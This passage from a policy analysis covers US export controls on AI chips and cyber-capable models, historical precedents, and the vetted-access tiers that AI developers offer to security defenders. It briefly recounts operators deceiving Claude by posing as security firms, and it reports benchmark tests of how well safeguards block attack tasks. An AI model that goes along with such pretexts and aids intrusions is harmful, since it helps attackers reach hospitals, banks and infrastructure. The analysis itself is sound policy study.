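Huang also objects that controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back, because Chinese developers that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei. Those sales give Huawei both money to develop better chips and customers who will help it fix its software.

How quickly this happens depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or parts. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei could make millions of chips that year but would run short of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. AI chips need this fast memory to keep their processors supplied with data, and BIS has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. If memory is the bottleneck, extra orders can't raise Huawei's output much in the short run, but they can over several years, because guaranteed demand helps pay for Chinese memory factories.

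This is a reason to consider controls further up the supply chain, on memory and manufacturing equipment. Even Schiffer, who thinks export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays.

### Thin enforcement

SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, AIAIAI.FYI reports. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. This rough conversion suggests far more leakage than the middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

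The rental rule is hard to police for a different reason. It depends on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers and on who ultimately owns those customers. A Chinese developer can rent through a new company in a third country, and the exporter may have no contact with that company. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, has proposed encouraging chipmakers to build in location features so that BIS can track exported chips. These features would reveal that a server had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese customer was logging in to a server still in Malaysia.

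Responsibility for the rule is also unclear. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to decide the licence applications and investigate violations.

Commerce has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. Those threats may persuade governments to act, but a government with few investigators can't stop evasion even if it wants to. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warned in April 2025 that broader controls could push business to other jurisdictions and leave officials knowing less about where models go. The same could happen with chips if buyers give up on American suppliers.

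### Defenders in the newly licensed countries

The five-country requirement depends on where a chip is going, regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. A bank in Jakarta now needs a licence for the most suitable chips if it wants to run an open-weight model on its own servers to keep its source code in-house. So does a Singaporean security company that wants to analyse malware for clients across the region.

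Neither has lost access to AI. They can use hosted American models, rent from an American cloud provider nearby or buy less powerful chips that BIS doesn't restrict. But the rule pushes them to depend on American companies soon after the June order showed how suddenly those companies can be forced to withdraw a service. Stamos expected companies to keep an open-weight model in reserve as a precaution, and the rule makes that harder in these countries.

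In the head-start calculation, s is slightly below 1 for a chip control. The loss is small if BIS approves ordinary buyers within weeks, and BIS could avoid it by exempting small purchases by banks, hospitals and security firms. The loss becomes significant if Nvidia's reported halt in shipments lasts a long time.

### Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that they are short of computing power. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that it had trained the model with less computing power than the leading closed models used, and that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower as a result. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

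These admissions are credible because companies seldom publicize their weaknesses, although a Chinese developer might also hope to persuade the US government to relax the controls or the Chinese government to pay for more chips.

Chinese chips have not fully replaced Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after repeatedly failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Chinese officials deserve part of the blame for the delay because they had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.

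Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas SemiAnalysis expected millions. Some of the difference may come from counting methods, because one finished Huawei processor can contain two separate pieces of silicon. Even so, any precise estimate of how far China is behind in computing relies on a very uncertain number.

Together with America's roughly sevenfold lead in computing power, this makes it likely that controls have limited how much Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve. It is less clear whether controls have delayed Chinese models by much. If g were 4, a sevenfold shortage alone would put Chinese developers almost 17 months behind, but evaluators measured a lag of three to eight months in 2026. Either Chinese developers are making up much of the difference in other ways, or computing power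 matters less than the formula assumes. Either way, further cuts to their computing power would probably delay them by less than the formula predicts.

### How long a chip control takes to affect attackers

Chip controls take time to work because developers keep the chips they already have. After BIS first restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, Nvidia legally sold China a modified version, the H800, until BIS tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after those sales had to stop.

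The November rule will probably take most of 2027 to affect hacking ability. Suppose a Chinese developer loses a rented cluster at the February deadline. The clearest effect would be on the next model it had planned to train there. Training would have taken four months, and tuning and testing another three, so the model would have come out in September 2027. Attackers would notice no difference before then. The developer may also adapt. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training onto chips inside China and use overseas computing to serve customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

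If the forecast for 2027 from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right, downloadable models may by September match the best closed models of late 2026. The rule can't prevent that if developers train those models on chips they already have, but it could delay the next generation, which may be more dangerous.

Chip controls also do little to stop attackers from using a model once its weights are public, because a criminal in Europe needs only a few chips to run it and can rent them without a licence.

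## Exceptions for defenders, from encryption to vetted access

Chip controls don't restrict defenders, but they work slowly. A control on a finished model works the same day, but it also restricts defenders unless officials write an exception for them. US officials have tried such exceptions to export controls on security technology twice, for encryption in the 1990s and for hacking tools in the 2010s.

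### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one. Until late 1996, the State Department licensed most encryption software as a munition, and American companies could not easily export products with keys longer than 40 bits. That November, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved licensing of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department then let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain customers' keys.

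Within two years, 56-bit keys were too weak. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, announced that a machine it had built for under $250,000 had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A well-funded criminal could now break the encryption of a foreign bank that relied on legally exported American software.

The Commerce Department responded with exceptions in late 1998. It dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let companies sell stronger encryption to banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in approved countries. Approval by sector suited suppliers that knew their customers, but not browsers that millions of strangers downloaded, and it lasted little more than a year.

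By then foreign buyers had alternatives. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999. The government was also losing in court to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing by a larger panel, but the government changed the rules before it took place.

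Under the rule of 14 January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in all but seven countries, after one technical review of each product. People could post freely available source code online if they told the Commerce Department where it was. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.

This history supports the open letter's warning that a control can weaken lawful users while others get equivalent tools elsewhere. However, encryption mainly protects people. Ransomware gangs use it to lock victims' files, but a strong hacking model might help them find a way into the network, which encryption doesn't do.

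The government also couldn't recall encryption code that people had already copied. The precedent therefore fits open-weight models much better than hosted ones. An exception for a hosted model can depend on how people behave after they get access, an option the Commerce Department didn't have in 1998.

### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software". They were worried about companies selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Their definition covered software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and then takes data, changes data, or makes a program run an outsider's instructions.

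Many ordinary exploits meet that definition. The countries did not control intrusion software itself, but they did control the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, and the technical knowledge for developing it. A researcher who explained a new exploit to a foreign software company might therefore be exporting controlled technology, even if the company needed the explanation to fix the flaw.

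In May 2015 BIS proposed requiring a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. It also planned to refuse licences by default for products with certain capabilities, including zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. BIS received almost 300 comments, many of them objecting to the effect on legitimate research, and never adopted the proposal.

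US negotiators went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in December 2017 its members exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, whoever is responsible for fixing it. Cyber incident response means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on why people share the technology and who receives it.

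BIS adopted the revised controls in October 2021, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports that took effect in March 2022. In outline, an exporter works through these steps:

1. Exports to most countries need no licence.
2. The exception doesn't apply to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.
3. It excludes most government customers in a group of countries that includes China and Russia.
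4. Private customers in China and Russia are also excluded, but banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies can receive many of the items. Vulnerability disclosure and incident response can continue too.
5. The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

The exporter checks the customer and decides whether the exception applies. Nobody has to log what the customer does afterwards, and the government can punish a violation only once it learns of one.

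The exception shows that officials can base a control on purpose and recipient and still restrict hostile governments. But it took more than eight years, and Mythos 5's lead over downloadable models in carrying out whole attacks lasted only about five months, so an exception for AI models would have to exist before the emergency.

The analogy also fails because a model, rather than a person, looks for the flaws. The 2017 exemptions protect people who discuss a flaw with each other, and a researcher usually knows whether the other person maintains the software. When a user gives a model some code and asks it to find flaws, the request doesn't establish whether the user maintains that software. However, the company hosting the model can keep a record of the whole exchange, which the exporter of a hacking tool can't.

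This exception would not have helped anyone in June, because the military-intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited rules out almost every licence exception. He therefore had to write a new exception by letter.

### The approved list of 26 June

Lutnick's solution was to name the organisations, rather than the individual analysts, that could have the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes an annex listing more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

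The passages of the letter that reporters published contain no logging rules, so Anthropic presumably still oversaw daily use. According to The State of AI, Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time, so he could remove an organisation that misused the model. Four days later he lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government, DW reports.

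GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use* notes that companies not on the list still needed a licence, and that many of those on it were already Glasswing members. Fatimah (2026) reported the next day, in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, that it was unclear which companies would get access. An organisation left off the list therefore could not compare itself with those on it or easily argue that it belonged there.

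Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that every organisation on the list was American, although the June order had also cut off cyber defenders at international partners. The list therefore left out overseas defenders whom the US government had approved before the order.

Lifting the controls did not immediately restore access for all of Anthropic's partners. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal website mythos.one, describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to US organisations as late as September. If that is right, a nationality filter stayed in place for more than two months after the legal requirement ended.

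### Project Glasswing

Since April, Anthropic had been keeping its own list of organisations allowed to use the model. It chose 11 launch partners, then added over 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most organisations couldn't simply apply to join. Amazon, which offered the model to some of its cloud customers, told them its account teams would contact the organisations on the list, according to the notice quoted by WaveSpeedAI.

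On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This is a sensible way to choose the first 200 organisations, because one fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. But it doesn't help choose the next 100,000, and Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

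Approving more organisations also makes leaks more likely. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one approved organisation in 1,000 loses control of its account each year. A list of 160 organisations would then have about one leak every six years, while a list of 200,000 would have 200 a year. In the head-start calculation, a longer list raises the share of defenders who keep access but may shorten the delay before attackers get it. Developers can reduce the damage by giving most members less than the full model.

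### Applying for access at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI had begun moving in this direction in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards checking who uses them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began as a single level of access, and on 6 October the company divided it into three. Both companies now vet applicants and relax the safeguards by different amounts:

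| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of their security work | Analyse malware, respond to incidents, check whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Proof of professional testing work, plus background checks on staff | Develop exploits and run authorised penetration tests |
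| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authority to test critical systems, and a need for more than Red Team Access | Test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | ID and a physical security key for individuals; a separate review for organisations | Analyse malware, review code, check patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Approval of the organisation and its intended use | Run advanced authorised tests and research vulnerabilities |

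Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic verifies identities itself for the first two tiers and reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, but applicants vouch for their own security controls. Even at the lowest tier, they must replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys at that tier. Attackers have run operations on stolen keys, and a key that expires within a week gives them much less time to use it.

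Anthropic keeps members' data by default to monitor for misuse, and people review automated flags. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme for internal work without data retention. If an intruder got into one of those accounts, Anthropic would have much less data to examine. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It prohibits, at every tier, extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

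OpenAI's rules are similar but tie the strongest models more closely to the higher tier. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue relaxes safeguards on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra needs Daybreak Red, and GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. Approval doesn't exempt a customer from data retention. OpenAI can still block, slow or reroute a request that looks dangerous, and individuals can lose approval if they turn off the required account security, according to its troubleshooting guide.

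Earlier, in April 2025, Google announced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, and invited selected researchers and organisations to request free access through a form. Google also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, where customers in the verification programme must switch on data sharing with Anthropic.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's access tiers on 50 CyScenarioBench tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users without membership, 46 tasks with Defense Access, and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

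Defense Access therefore still prevents most complete attacks, even if an impostor gets in. Red Team Access relies almost entirely on vetting and monitoring. It may also give approved firms more ability to attack than Mythos 5, the model that officials shut down in June. Opus 5.5 completed 68% of the tasks on CyScenarioBench, compared with a 36.7% success rate for Mythos 5. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have used different tasks or settings for the two models.

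These tests are Anthropic's own, and they measure how well the tiers stop attacks, not how often Defense Access blocks the defensive work it is supposed to allow. Anthropic warns members that it sometimes will. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work for customers outside the programme.

### Giving defenders the fix without the model

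A developer can also run the model on a customer's behalf and share only the results. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from letting users steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can't ask for an exploit.

Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. The tool rates the severity of each suspected flaw, and a person must approve any fix. Security companies are also building Mythos 5 into their own products. These companies know their customers, and both they and Anthropic monitor whether the model stays on task.

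This lets Anthropic reach many more defenders without vetting each of them as a possible attacker. But an attacker who obtains somebody else's source code could submit it for scanning and get a list of flaws, so Anthropic still has to check who owns the code. An expert could also learn much of what an exploit needs from a detailed finding, even if the tool never writes the exploit.

Some proposals would also give defenders access sooner. The voluntary 30-day preview under Executive Order 14409 gives government defenders a head start, but hospitals, banks and software maintainers could get the model a month later than they otherwise would. They get a head start only if the developer then delays the public release. Serious flaws found with Mythos Preview took about two weeks on average to patch in May, so a 30-day delay could allow time to write a patch but would leave users little time to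 install it.

### Four hard cases

**A volunteer who maintains a software library abroad** lost access under the 12 June order, and the 26 June list did not help. Under the October rules, a maintainer can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual, with a photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The application requirements do not specify a nationality. The maintainer needs a paid subscription, but Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship* offers six months free to maintainers of widely used code, such as a library with 500 dependent projects.

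OpenAI requires a paid plan and a physical security key, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. If OpenAI's identity check fails, its support staff can't override or explain the result. Some volunteers work under pseudonyms and won't send a passport to an American company. They can use OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for open-source projects that Anthropic (2026) launched on 8 October. But many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so they may not need another scan.

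A small hospital would be unlikely to meet Glasswing's test, because an attack on it wouldn't affect 100 million people. It also can't do much with a code scanner, since other companies wrote most of its software. It benefits most when those companies find and fix flaws and somebody installs the fixes.

The hospital could hire a security firm that uses Claude under Anthropic's rules for managed services. The firm's staff would operate the model and give the hospital only finished work they had reviewed. Anthropic approves each such service separately, usually in about a week. It has also launched a programme that sends engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure, but the programme starts with power, water, transport and government systems. The hospital would therefore have more trouble finding money and staff than meeting the access rules.

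**An allied government.** NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly had access to Mythos Preview before the order (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Three weeks later, the approved list for Mythos 5 included no foreign organisations. Existing law is less restrictive for conventional hacking tools. Under the 2022 licence exception, an American company can generally sell them to a Dutch ministry without a licence.

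Officials could reply that Mythos 5 was far more capable than those tools, and that an allied ministry may have intruders on its network. The risk of intruders is a reason to inspect the ministry's security, not to exclude all foreign governments. Anthropic's Red Team tier accepts government testing teams, and OpenAI has a separate application for governments. But an ally that wants to use Anthropic's highest tier to test its own power grid must go through a review in which the US government takes part. The ally might reasonably want a written agreement that requires notice before anyone withdraws its access.

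A penetration tester's requests look exactly like an attacker's. Only the client's permission makes the work lawful, and that permission isn't visible to the model. The Chinese operators in 2025 exploited this by telling Claude that they worked for security firms.

Anthropic now asks for evidence from outside the conversation. An established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or public credit for a recent vulnerability. A smaller one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent client work. A patient intelligence service could set up such a firm, but if Anthropic caught it, replacing it might take another year. The operators with 3,500 fraudulent accounts showed that a banned ordinary account is much easier to replace.

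Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts individual applications for its offensive tiers, so a skilled tester who works alone can get only Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Firms need a second approval from Anthropic to use the model for clients, and Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak for customer-facing work and sends firms that want to do such work to a separate partner programme.

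### Who gets onto the list

The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners. Ten are large American companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and the other is the Linux Foundation itself, an American non-profit. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which are also partners, sell security products, so early access could help them compete with smaller companies as well as protect their customers.

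The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access concentrates power over AI in a few companies and US agencies and distracts from making systems harder to attack. It notes that the administration, while restricting models, proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency.

One reply is that large companies maintain the software everyone else uses, so their early access protects people who never use the model. This is persuasive for browsers and operating systems, and Anthropic reports a very large number of verified flaws from its partners. However, the benefit depends on fixes reaching users and is hard for outsiders to check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity could find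 only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months.

Access has also widened, from about 50 hand-picked organisations in April to a programme in October that individuals can apply to join. The Stimson Center essay, written in June, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for a model as new as Mythos. The October tiers address much of its complaint about who gets access, but they don't address its objection to who makes that decision.

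Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that this kind of control turns companies into gatekeepers, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's. A developer could be slow to approve a security firm that competes with its own scanning product, and the firm would struggle to prove the motive. Companies can also remove access by mistake. OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of a fault in its verification process, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

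Letting the government decide would not necessarily be fairer, since the 26 June list came with no published criteria. The 2022 licence exception is a better model in this respect, because anyone can read its conditions and work out whether they qualify. Officials could write a similar exception for hosted models that lets a developer admit anyone who passes specified identity and security checks, provided it keeps logs and reports misuse. Applicants who are refused would also need reasons and an independent appeal.

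Independent bodies could do more of the vetting too. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from organisations such as CREST, which certifies penetration testers. If every AI developer recognised the same credentials, a small firm could be vetted once, and no single AI company could shut it out of the market. But accreditation costs money and may be harder for a freelancer in Nairobi to obtain than for a consultancy in London.

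The Stimson Center's point about resources is harder to answer by changing who gets access. Anthropic has committed up to $135 million in credits for using its models on defence, including $35 million for open-source security, but its direct donations to open-source security groups came to $4 million. Credits can be used to find flaws and draft patches, but not to pay a volunteer to review those patches or someone at a small hospital to install them.
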